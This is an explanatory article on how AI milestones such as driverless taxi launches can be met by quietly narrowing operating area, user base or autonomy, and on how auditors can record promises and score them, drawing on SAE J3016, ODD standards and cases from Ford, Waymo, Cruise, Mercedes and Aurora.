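# Narrowing a system's deployment scope to meet announced AI milestones: how to detect it and how to score it

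## What an AI milestone promises and how its scope can shrink

A milestone is a publicly announced achievement with a target date. Companies that build AI systems often set milestones months or years ahead, and investors, regulators and forecasters use them to judge how fast a technology is moving. Checking the date is easy, but checking how much of the achievement was delivered is harder, because companies rarely specify where the system will work, who will be able to use it or how much human help it will need. A developer who is running out of time can therefore deliver less by the same date and under the same name.

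In January, a hypothetical firm promises "a driverless taxi service" in a city of 900,000 people by the end of June. On 28 June it opens a service with ten cars, which run from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. in dry weather, within a district that covers 12 of the city's 150 square miles. Two hundred invited riders can book them. Every car carries a safety monitor, an employee who watches the driving and can intervene. The firm announces in a press release that its driverless taxi service has launched on schedule.

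Did the firm keep its promise? It is June, and the cars are carrying passengers in the city. But they cover 8% of the city's area for half the day, the firm has invited one rider for every 4,500 residents, and every ride so far has had an employee aboard.

### Where, for whom, and with how much help

January's promise and June's service differ in deployment scope, which has three parts: where and when the system operates (its domain), who can use it (its user base), and how much it does without human help (its autonomy). Each can shrink independently without any change to the words "driverless taxi service".

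The obvious way to cut the domain is to serve a smaller district. Limits on hours, weather, speed and duration also cut it, but less visibly. For example, a six-week pilot looks the same on opening day as a permanent service. The legal scholar Smith (2020), in *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements*, adds the subtler possibility that the developer or its partners may have changed the roads to suit the cars. A system that can drive on unmodified streets will spread to new places much more easily than one that needs extra equipment at every junction.

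A company can shrink the user base with invitation lists and conditions of entry. Smith contrasts an automated pizza delivery service open to everyone in a city with the staged delivery of a single pizza. Both can produce the same headline. Fleet size also limits how many people can use the service. If each of the invented firm's ten cars makes 20 trips a day, the service provides 200 trips in total, so opening the app to all 900,000 residents would mostly lengthen the queue.

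Autonomy is the hardest part for a bystander to judge, because the human help may be out of sight. A human monitor can sit in the car, follow in another car or watch from a remote center. What a remote worker does also varies widely. Smith imagines a car that reaches a crash scene and cannot confidently find its way past. The remote worker might give it permission to proceed, label an object it could not classify, suggest a path it is free to reject, or set a path it must follow. The worker might also send the steering and braking commands directly, in which case a human is driving the car remotely.

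A firm can also narrow one part of a system's scope to make progress on another. If it wants to remove the monitors from its cars by June, it may do so by restricting the cars to quieter streets, and the gain in autonomy can hide the fact that the cars now operate in a smaller area.

### Who responds when something fails

Automated driving is a good place to study shrinking scope because it has a formal vocabulary for two of the three parts, domain and autonomy. The vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, better known as J3016. Its term for the domain is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and hours. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that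 operates only within a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions have to hold at once, so either rain at noon or a trip across town would put the invented firm's cars outside their ODD.

J3016 defines six levels of autonomy, from 0 (no automation) to 5. The levels that matter for milestones are 2 to 5, and the best way to tell them apart is by who must respond when a part breaks or the car reaches the edge of its ODD.

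| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who must respond to a failure | Limited ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed; a human watches the road and supervises | The human, at once | Yes |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | A human, normally after the system asks | Yes |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system | Yes |
| 5, full automation | The system | The system | No: it can drive wherever a typically skilled human could |

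If a sensor fails, a Level 3 system alerts the human and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. A Level 4 system has to come to a stable stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition, without relying on anyone. It might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and summon help, and the passenger can sleep through this. A system that can do this in most situations but sometimes needs a person remains at Level 3, and SAE International expressly rules out calling it a "partial" Level 4.

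Level 4 is demanding because the vehicle must handle its own failures, but it sets no minimum size for the area where the vehicle operates. SAE International treats the level and the ODD as independent, and points out that Level 4 vehicles have existed for decades as airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed tracks. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has to meet much higher technical demands than those shuttles do. The invented firm could cut its district from 12 square miles to a single block and still qualify for Level 4, as long as its cars handled their own failures there.

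For this reason, the standard requires both the level and the ODD for an accurate description of any system between Levels 1 and 4. Smith calls the pair a promise to the public about what the system can do. On that view, "Level 4 by June" is an incomplete promise because it leaves out the ODD. A manufacturer may also limit the ODD for business reasons such as revenue or risk management, so a small ODD does not prove that the technology is weak.

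The level is also weak evidence because the manufacturer assigns it. According to SAE International, a level describes what the designers intend the finished system to do, and no practical set of tests can conclusively verify it. A prototype designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile. The invented firm can correctly put "Level 4" in its press release while it still has a monitor in every car.

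Smith deals with this by separating the aspirational level, which the developer hopes to reach, from the functional level, at which the car operates today. A car that needs an attentive safety driver has an aspirational level of 4 and a functional level of 2. He takes the driver's presence as a sign that the developer does not yet trust the car alone, and in 2020 he saw few other good explanations for it in the United States. The inference is reasonable but, as he partly concedes, loose, because two developers with equally good cars may demand different amounts of confidence before they remove the driver.

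J3016 permits remote assistance at Level 4, in which a person advises the car or confirms a choice while the system does all the driving. It separates this from remote driving, in which the person steers or brakes. The roboticist Brooks (2026) is therefore mistaken about the standard when he argues, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that taxi services whose cars ask remote humans for guidance offer somewhat less than Level 4. But he has a point about promises. Someone who heard "no human needed" would not have pictured a staffed control room, so a service can meet the definition of Level 4 and still fall short of what its audience understood.

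### Five ways a milestone can end

The invented firm meets its milestone as promised if, by 30 June, residents across the city can book a car with no employee in it. The milestone is late if that same service opens in November, and missed if it never opens and the firm offers nothing smaller in its place. Late and missed milestones look the same on 1 July, so scorers have to decide beforehand how long to wait before recording a miss.

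Which of the two remaining outcomes the ten cars belong to depends on whether the firm discloses the reduction as prominently as it made the promise. Under open descoping, the firm announces that it is starting with one district, invited riders and a monitor in each car, and adds that it promised more in January. Under quiet narrowing, it claims to have met the January milestone and leaves the reductions to the small print or omits them. Starting with ten supervised cars may be the most responsible thing the firm could do in either case. Neither outcome delivers the original promise, but open descoping lets the public see how far the firm has got.

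A launch can be both late and narrowed (ten cars, in November), so it helps to record the date and the scope separately. The promise may also have been vague. "In a city" does not strictly mean the whole city, and the firm could fairly argue that it always planned to serve one district. It would find it harder to defend a narrow reading of "taxi service", which suggests that the public can hail a ride, and harder still to defend one of "driverless". SAE International reserves "driverless operation" for trips on which nobody aboard is a driver or is standing by to become one. A trip with someone aboard whose job is to supervise the car and step in does not meet that definition, even though the system may still be labeled Level 4.

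### Who needs to know the difference

Automated taxis attract investors mainly because they could save the cost of drivers, so the number of people monitoring the cars matters. Smith suggests checking whether a service has fewer human monitors than cars. The invented firm has ten of each, so it could have carried the same passengers with ten drivers in ordinary taxis.

The rules that regulators apply to a system can depend on its scope. Under the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies have needed a state authorization since 28 May 2026 to carry goods or passengers commercially in automated vehicles without a human driver. They must also acknowledge in writing that each vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists that term among the statute's definitions, along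 with the ODD and Levels 3 to 5, and notes that each day of unauthorized operation is a separate offense. If the invented firm worked in Texas, it would need to know whether its monitor counted as a human driver. In California, according to Smith (2020), the need for permission depended on the developer's stated aim. Uber needed permission to test cars that it called automated, while Tesla needed none for driver assistance features, although both companies' systems required human supervision. A developer can thus have a reason to claim less for its system when dealing with a regulator than it claims elsewhere.

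People may misuse a system they believe needs no supervision, and they may also make plans around it. SAE International observes that for a person who cannot drive, only a Level 5 vehicle would meet all the needs that a conventional car meets for someone who can. A blind resident living a mile outside the invented firm's district has gained very little from the June launch, whatever its automation level.

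The damage to people who estimate AI progress is slower. Smith argues that when reporters call supervised cars "driverless", readers come to think the technology is further along than it is, and then look for nontechnical reasons why it spreads so slowly. They may also overlook real advances. His example is the decision by Waymo, Google's sister company, to take safety drivers out of some of its cars, which would hardly be news to readers who thought the cars were already driverless.

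### When the words move by themselves

The scope of a promise can shrink without anyone intending it, when the words change meaning. Brooks, who has reviewed his own technology predictions every January since he made them in 2018, gives the history of "self-driving car". The phrase originally meant a privately owned family car that would take its passengers wherever they told it to go, with no driver aboard or at a distance. People now use it for taxi services that feel like Uber without the driver, and the services he describes have remote staff on call. "Flying car" similarly used to mean a vehicle that could both fly and drive on roads, but now covers electric helicopters that carry passengers between fixed landing sites. Brooks expects "humanoid robot" to change too, with wheels replacing legs and grippers replacing hands, as the surviving companies redefine what they do "without renaming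 it".

Brooks probably oversimplifies the starting point. By 2021 SAE International was advising against using the term "self-driving" at all, because people applied it to cars with no driver present, cars in which no human was doing the driving, and cars in which a system did any part of the driving. The term seems to have had several meanings at once, the most modest of which was the easiest to satisfy, rather than one meaning that gave way to another. The drift is not always innocent either, since Brooks also complains that companies do not advertise how often their cars need help.

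Still, a change in vocabulary differs from quiet narrowing, which requires a particular developer to claim to have kept a particular promise. But the change can have the same effect without the developer doing anything. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, most of them made by industry executives around 2017. Eighteen have passed their dates, and by his reading none has come true. A scorer who applied the looser 2026 meaning to the same chart could well count more of them as true, even if the executives had said nothing further.

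## Recording the original promise

The best way to keep a promise's meaning from shifting is to record what it meant on the day of the announcement or soon after, and never edit that record. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, does this with his own forecasts. He leaves the 2018 wording unchanged, including typos, and puts each year's verdict in a separate column with a date on every comment, so a reader can see what he first wrote and when he qualified it.

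An auditor should record the promise's exact words, speaker, date and audience, and save a copy with an independent service such as the Internet Archive, since a company can rewrite or delete its own page. The speaker matters because a chief executive can commit a company, while an engineer on a conference panel may only be guessing. The audience matters because developers sometimes claim less to regulators than to others.

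The next step is to break the wording into seven fields. The task is what the system will do, such as carrying paying passengers. Domain, user base and autonomy make up the deployment scope. Quantity is the number of vehicles, rides or cities. The date field should show whether the deadline applies to a launch or only to the start of production. The conditions field lists anything the speaker said must happen first, such as regulatory approval.

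The invented firm's January promise gives a task and a date. It only partly specifies the domain ("in a city") and the autonomy ("driverless"), and it doesn't specify the user base, quantity or conditions. The auditor should leave whatever is missing visibly blank, because later readers will mistake guesses for the firm's own words.

### A checklist for the domain

Engineers who specify an ODD also have to spell out what "in a city" leaves open, and standards bodies have written checklists for them. The current international checklist is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). Khastgir (2020) had earlier set out a British one, PAS 1883, in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard, but the 2020 edition still has useful worked examples. The ISO and British taxonomies sort operating conditions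 into the same three classes.

| Class | Main attributes | What to ask about a taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones; road types, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surfaces; junctions; bridges, tunnels and rail crossings; buildings and street lights; roadworks | Which streets can it use, and inside what boundary? |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain and snow; fog, dust and smoke; daylight and darkness; data and positioning signals | In what conditions does it stop running? |
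| Dynamic elements | Amount and type of traffic, including pedestrians and animals; the vehicle's own speed | Can it handle rush hour, and how fast can it go? |

A seemingly minor entry in an operational design domain (ODD) checklist can matter more than the boundary on the map. One of Khastgir's sample checklists allows motorways and other large roads but excludes minor roads. A taxi with that ODD could cross the city but couldn't reach most homes.

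Weather limits are better recorded as numbers than as adjectives. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimeters an hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. A car that "works in the rain" might handle only light rain and stop in an ordinary shower. He also describes a trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in a way that an auditor could copy. The vehicles could run by day or night, in wind of up to 15 meters per second and rain of up to 10 millimeters an hour, but only in spaces they shared with pedestrians and cyclists, not on motorways or minor roads.

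A list of yes-or-no answers misses limits that depend on a combination of conditions. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 kilometers an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. Some limits also fall outside the taxonomy. Khastgir does not count the human driver or dispatcher as part of the ODD, so the auditor has to record any human help under autonomy. He classifies light but not clock time, so opening hours need their own line. ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, accepts in its *OpenODD Concept Paper* that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. For a milestone outside driving, such as OpenAI's promised research intern, the auditor has to draw up an equivalent list from scratch.

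ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real-world conditions in which people expect the system to work. "A driverless taxi service in a city" describes a target domain. If the invented firm publishes an ODD in May that covers 12 square miles, that ODD specifies what the firm built. The auditor should file it as a new document and leave the January entry unchanged.

### What to do with the blanks

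*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two ASAM modes for interpreting what the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) leaves unmentioned. In the restrictive mode, anything unmentioned is outside the ODD, and in the permissive mode it is inside. ISO requires unmentioned details to be treated as included in two situations. A developer who lists rainfall without giving an intensity has included every intensity, and one who names a zone has included everything in it except what the definition expressly rules out.

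Under ISO's rule for zones, the phrase "in a city" would commit the hypothetical firm to every street. But people who write press releases haven't agreed to that rule, and an auditor who applies it afterwards is making up part of the promise. Three other ways to interpret what a promise leaves unstated are more defensible.

The literal minimum is the smallest delivery that would satisfy the promise as worded. It is fair to speakers because it holds them only to what they said, and two scorers applying it will usually agree. But it also rewards vagueness. The invented firm could claim success by running one car around one block for one paying passenger on 30 June, and a vaguer promise in January would have let it deliver even less.

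Another approach is to ask what an ordinary listener understood at the time. Investors and the public acted on that understanding, so it is the best guide to what the promise was worth to the firm. Critics can abuse this approach by picking the most dramatic headline and holding the firm to it. To prevent this, the auditor should collect several reports from the week of the announcement, including some from the trade press, and keep only the claims that appear in most of them.

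The auditor can also look at how the speaker explained the promise in interviews and at press conferences. These explanations are the most direct evidence of what the firm intended, and they often answer questions that the other two readings leave open. But the firm could later rely on a caveat that hardly anyone heard. If the founder said on an obscure podcast in January that "the city" meant downtown, the firm could produce the recording in July. The record should therefore show where each explanation appeared and how prominent it was. It should list anything the firm says after the first few weeks as a dated revision, since by then the firm may know that it is running late.

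None of the three is enough alone, so an auditor should write down all of them before the deadline. Once the result is known, a scorer can see which reading leads to which verdict, and even a careful scorer may then adjust the terms. Brooks gives a candid example in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In mid-2026 he explained that he had meant "really driverless" but would now count services in which a remote human can intervene, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat.

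The change made his own forecast easier to prove wrong, and he announced it. It did not affect his verdict, because Waymo had served only five cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026. But someone with a stake in the answer could just as easily relax a criterion in their own favor, and without an earlier record nobody could show that the criterion had changed.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test, also known as the clarity test. The wording passes if someone who knew every fact about the future, but could not read your mind, could answer the question without asking what you meant.

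The question "Will the firm open a driverless taxi service in the city by the end of June?" fails the clairvoyant test, because a clairvoyant who can see all ten cars, the invited riders and the monitors still has to ask whether a car with a monitor is driverless. A better version would be "At noon on 30 June, can any adult resident book a paid ride through the firm's app, without an invitation, between any two addresses in the city, in a car with no employee aboard?" The clairvoyant might still ask whether one closed street makes the answer no, so it would help to specify a share of addresses, such as 95%. The auditor can write one such question for each of the three readings. Writing these questions is also most of the work of drafting rules for a prediction market.

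Brooks was more careful than most forecasters but still failed the test. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, and he specified that a service would count even with fixed pickup points and limits on weather and hours. In 2019 Waymo began carrying passengers in Chandler, Arizona, with no human driver in the car. Brooks ruled that this did not count because, as he explained in the 2022 scorecard, people at a base were in constant contact with the cars, rescue vehicles sometimes brought out a human driver, and, most importantly, the number of rides was tiny.

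These are reasonable objections, but the original wording set no minimum number of rides. In 2018, a clairvoyant who foresaw the Chandler service would have had to ask Brooks about a minimum, about the remote staff, and probably about whether Chandler counted as a major city.

A question can pass the test without being worth asking. For example, "Will the firm's June press release contain the word 'driverless'?" passes, but we would learn almost nothing about the cars from the answer.

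### Ford's promise for 2021

On 16 August 2016, Ford announced that it intended to put a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" into commercial operation in 2021 as part of a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reproduces the full press release, and an auditor could use it to fill in the record as follows.

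| Field | What Ford announced | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Commercial ride-hailing or ride-sharing | Who would run the service |
| Domain | Nothing | Cities, road types, weather and hours |
| User base | Customers of the service | How many, and whether by invitation |
| Autonomy | Level 4-capable, with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal | Whether remote staff would help |
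| Quantity | "High-volume" | Any number |
| Date | In 2021 | The month |
| Conditions | None | Whether the plan depended on regulators |

The strength of Ford's commitment varies within the release. Ford "targets" a vehicle in the headline and states an "intent" in the opening sentence, but later says without qualification that the vehicle will have no steering wheel or pedals and will be available in high volumes. Recording only one of these statements would make the promise look firmer or softer than it was.

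Journalists also moved the deadline. Ford's phrase "in 2021" gave it until 31 December of that year. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that the car would be on the road within five years, which would mean by 16 August 2021. Her headline and several others used "by 2021", which could mean by 1 January. Electrek changed the event as well, reporting that Ford planned to start producing the cars by 2021, whereas Ford had promised to have them in commercial operation.

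The most valuable detail in the release is that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. "Level 4-capable" alone would be easy to satisfy, since even a supervised prototype can carry that label. But without those controls, a safety driver could not take over in the usual way, so it would be hard for Ford to narrow the system's autonomy without visibly changing the car.

The promise was much less specific about the operating domain. It said nothing about weather or hours. The release did mention that Ford had demonstrated its test cars in snow and driven them at night in complete darkness, so a reader might well have expected the taxis to do the same, but it was describing past tests. "High-volume" is only slightly more specific. Ford expected to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016 and to triple that in 2017, so a high volume presumably meant more than 90, though nobody could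 say how many more.

Taken literally, Ford's promise required only that these vehicles carry paying passengers somewhere in 2021, perhaps in one sunny district. ITS International (2016) noticed how much the Level 4 label allowed, pointing out that it was one level below full automation and "mode-specific".

Coverage for general readers made the plan sound bigger. Fortune ran Korosec's *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* (2016). Out-Law News' *Ford targets 2021 for delivering driverless cars for the mass market* went further than Ford had, even though the article quoted Ford's statement that it was designing the vehicle for commercial mobility services. An auditor collecting these reports would record the claims about mass production and the absence of a driver, but leave out the claim about the mass market.

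Ford's own explanations support that choice. Alexander (2016), in *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future*, reports Ford saying that individuals would not be able to buy an autonomous vehicle until several years after 2021. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* quotes Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, promising a "full leap" into full autonomy. These remarks narrow the user base and confirm the promise of full autonomy, but they don't specify the domain.

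The blanks did not matter, because Ford openly missed the milestone on all three readings. In April 2020 it postponed the launch to 2022, citing the pandemic, and in October 2022 it announced the closure of Argo AI, the company developing its driving system. If Ford had instead opened a small service in 2021 with a few cars that had no steering wheels, the literal minimum and the listener's reading would have led to different verdicts, and scorers would have needed the record to explain why.

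### A forecast too vague to miss

In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) describes his table of executives' predictions as a snapshot from March 2017. It shows when each executive spoke, the target year, and an arrow wherever he had noticed a retraction. That is enough to check dates but not scope. The number of entries is also uncertain. Brooks counted 23 predictions in January 2022 but only 20 in 2026, possibly because some forecasts had two dates, such as nuTonomy's plan for taxis in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020. Numbering the entries at the start would have avoided the problem.

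Brooks took the predictions from a website, apparently Driverless Future, which hosts *Autonomous car forecasts*. The list there includes Ford's promise and a much vaguer forecast from April 2016, in which Johann Jungwirth, Volkswagen's head of digitalization strategy, expected the first self-driving cars to be on the market by 2019 but did not claim that they would be Volkswagens.

The record for this forecast has no place, number of cars or level of automation, and "on the market" could mean on sale to the public or available to ride in. A friendly scorer could call the forecast correct by pointing to Waymo's cars in Chandler, while a hostile one could object that nobody could buy a Waymo. Jungwirth's explanation does not help, since he made clear only that Volkswagen was not committing itself. An auditor should log such a statement as a forecast about the industry, mark it unscorable on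 the day it appears, and leave it out of any count of promises kept or broken.

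## Measuring what was deployed

The next step is to compare the promise with what the company had put on the road by the deadline. The launch announcement is a poor guide, because the company picks the numbers in it. Permits, regulatory filings and test rides are better, but they cover the three parts of deployment scope unevenly. An auditor can usually establish where a service operates and can often estimate how many people it serves, but may never find out how much human help it gets.

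### Where and when it works

Companies and reporters usually describe a taxi service's domain by its area. For example, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported an expansion due within a single week in October. Anyone can measure area from a published map, but passengers buy trips, and the service can only provide a trip if both ends are inside the boundary.

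The share of a city's area that a service covers can overstate how useful a small service is and understate how quickly it improves as it expands. The hypothetical firm's district covers 8% of its city. If trips began and ended at random points, the service could carry only the 0.64% of trips (8% of 8%) that both start and end in the district, and doubling the district would quadruple that share. Real trips are often short and cluster around busy places, so the true share would be higher, and for a downtown district it might even exceed 8%.

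A better measure is the share of trips people already make that the service could have carried, counted from a household travel survey or taxi records. A trip counts only if it meets the boundary, road, speed, time and weather limits all at once. If 5% of the city's trips stay inside the district, and 60% of those take place in dry weather between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., the service could carry 3% of trips. Travel surveys are often several years old, so this is an estimate. If there is no trip data, the share of residents living inside the boundary is a reasonable substitute, though it doesn't show whether they can reach a job or a hospital.

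Cruise's robotaxi service shows how much a map can leave out. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, the state's first permit to sell rides to the public in cars with no safety driver. Cruise could run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour. It had to stop for heavy rain, fog or smoke, and for any hail, sleet or snow. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), the service also excluded the dense downtown core, active rail crossings and lanes with light rail. The permitted hours made up a third of the day, but far less than a third of a city's trips happen overnight.

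San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office objected that the service area excluded the neighborhoods the city had designated as Equity Priority Communities. Cruise answered that the state had set no equity targets and that the company planned to cover the whole city eventually. The regulator agreed that its rules did not require service in any particular area. It later let Cruise operate throughout San Francisco at all hours, but General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and ended it a year later.

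The limits on Cruise look severe beside those on Waymo, which held a different kind of permit. In February 2022, the CPUC had authorized Waymo to carry passengers in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour, but with a safety driver in every car (CPUC, 2022). By that summer, Waymo's permit covered a much broader domain than Cruise's but allowed less autonomy, so ranking them on either one alone would have been misleading.

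A permit also sets only the outer limit of a service. In August 2026, CPUC (2026) ruled on the passenger safety plan for Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the company's next quarterly filing listed 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Because Waymo had said it would expand gradually and redacted the number of trips in each tract, Hubbard treats the longer list as a statement of intent. Adding up the population of those tracts would count many people who could not yet get a ride.

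A domain can also shrink after launch without any change to the boundary. In 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, then gradually resumed from the end of July. A resident at the edge of the service area could still have been covered but lost the only fast route across it. Checking the price and travel time of the same few trips every month would catch such a change.

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for private cars, was usable less often than a map of its approved roads would suggest. In June 2023 the California DMV (2023) allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer it on highways in five regions of the state and on the interstate to Nevada. The system could operate only in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour, and not in construction zones, heavy rain or heavy fog. Open highway traffic moves much faster than that, so owners could use Drive Pilot mainly in traffic jams. The best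 measure would be the share of an owner's miles on which the system was available, but probably only Mercedes could calculate it.

Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reports that Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its new flagship, the updated S-Class, in January 2026. A spokesman said the company did not want to sell a system with little benefit to customers. The replacement works on city streets across the country but needs constant supervision. Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", a level that does not exist in J3016. According to WardsAuto, the company still plans a later Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a hands-free feature that will work at up to 85 but remains Level 2. Mercedes has in effect given up autonomy to gain a much wider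 domain, so the change would look like progress to someone tracking only the domain and like a retreat to someone tracking only the level.

### Who can use it

In November 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said the company would launch a driverless ride-hailing service and was working to make it "available to the public" (Fortune, 2017). The following March Waymo said it would launch a commercial service before the end of 2018, and in early December it opened Waymo One near Phoenix. Waymo (2018) said that at first it would offer the service to hundreds of people already in its test program and have trained drivers supervise the cars. Intelligent Transport's *Waymo launches its first commercial self-driving car service* (2018) put the number of riders at 400, in four suburbs. About 1.2 million people lived in those suburbs, so Waymo had admitted roughly one resident in 3,000.

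Two articles disagreed on whether Waymo had met its milestone. The Drive's *Waymo Finally Launches Its Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service* (2018) recalled the March promise and reported that the service was now operational. In Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018), Brad Templeton, who had worked on the project in its early years, wrote that Waymo had missed its target of a real service in 2018, since the launch differed from the earlier test program mainly in its polish and in charging fares. He thought the caution sensible, because an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in the same area that March. The articles agree on the facts but imply different definitions of a commercial service. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, almost two years after the launch.

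Waymo is now far bigger, but the date it opens to the public in a city can still be ambiguous. On 2 September 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo had opened public access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities. Waymo was admitting people gradually, after tens of thousands had signed up. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) did not announce until 14 October that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and ride. A forecast that Waymo would open to the public in San Diego by the end of September would therefore have been correct if gradual admission counts as opening, but wrong if anyone must be able to ride. An auditor can settle the matter by creating an account with no connection to the company and recording the date of the first ride it can book.

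Fleet size is harder to establish because Waymo does not publish it by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars over about 330 square miles in the San Francisco region and more than 500 over about 350 square miles in Phoenix. By these estimates, San Francisco has about two and a half times as many cars per square mile, even though Phoenix has the larger area.

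Estimates like these are hard to check in California. Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting* (2026) found only 134 vehicle identifiers in the state's public filings, across all companies, because the rest were redacted or missing. Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles total more than 2,100 vehicles for Waymo alone.

The share of ride requests that a company fulfills shows whether it has enough cars. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, Waymo received 3.9 million requests in California in the last quarter of 2025 and fulfilled 95.5% of them. That is a good result for people who could request a ride, but it excludes people who live outside the service area or are still on a waiting list, and probably some who see a long wait and close the app. The invented firm could report 100% by fulfilling every request from its 200 riders. An auditor should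 therefore report the share of requests fulfilled alongside the share of residents who can make one.

People with access to the app can't always use the service. When Cruise applied for its 2022 permit, Disability Rights California protested that the company had to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles or an equivalent service. Cruise replied that neither the permit rules nor federal disability law required it to buy them. The user base should exclude residents who cannot get into any of the cars, even if they have access to the app.

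### How much people help

What the people who help an automated vehicle can do depends on where they are. A safety driver can steer and brake immediately. A monitor in the passenger seat may only be able to stop the car, and one in a following car or a control room depends on a radio link. Moving the monitor also changes what a passenger sees but may not save any labor. Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision* (2026) describes how Tesla moved its monitors in Austin from the front of the car to a second car behind it. Smith's comparison of monitors with cars should therefore include every employee whose job is to watch or respond, wherever they are.

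The trucking company Aurora shows why the duties of a person on board matter as well as where they sit. On 1 May 2025 it announced that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver, and that its truck had covered more than 1,200 miles without one. About two weeks later its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, and moved the observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the front.

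Urmson said that the observer would not drive and that the system would still handle everything, including pulling over if something failed. If so, the truck remained at Level 4, and Aurora could argue that it was still driverless. But there was a person in the driver's seat, and the customer saved nothing on labor. An auditor should record both the automation level and whether anyone was in the driver's seat, with dates, because a scorer would have reached different verdicts for 2 May and 1 June.

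Outsiders can see someone in a truck, but they depend on companies' disclosures to learn about remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by his office, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often remote workers help their vehicles.

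Markey, a critic of the industry, treats the refusals as grounds for doubting how autonomous the vehicles are. The refusals don't show that the cars need help often, since a company may want to hide its costs from competitors. But a company whose cars almost never needed help would have a good reason to say so.

The answers were more informative about what remote staff can do. Nearly all the companies said their workers only advise, while the vehicle does the driving. Tesla said its workers can take control and drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour, which makes them remote drivers while they do so. The companies also said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office responds with a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car, while driving itself, illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote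 worker.

Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the key number for the whole industry, because it will determine whether the services make money. Since 2025 his scorecard has included a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that appear to need no human but depend on people whose role the companies never disclose. The category helps a scorer who has to choose between yes and no, but the scorer still has to guess as long as the companies keep the rate secret.

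Hubbard reports from California filings that Waymo's remote team helped a car in 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, over 33.3 million miles and 4.08 million rides. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. The state defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds from which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If the filing uses this definition, it leaves out every request that a worker answered faster, and the true number of requests could be many times higher.

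The trend in stops depends on the denominator. Stops per mile did not change from the previous quarter. But Waymo drove 18% more miles while giving 3% fewer rides, since its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so stops per ride rose by about a fifth. Stops per mile better measure how well the system drives, and stops per ride better measure how much labor each sale needs. An auditor should choose between them before seeing the results.

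### When every car asks at once

An average rate of assistance can also hide how a service behaves on a bad day. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

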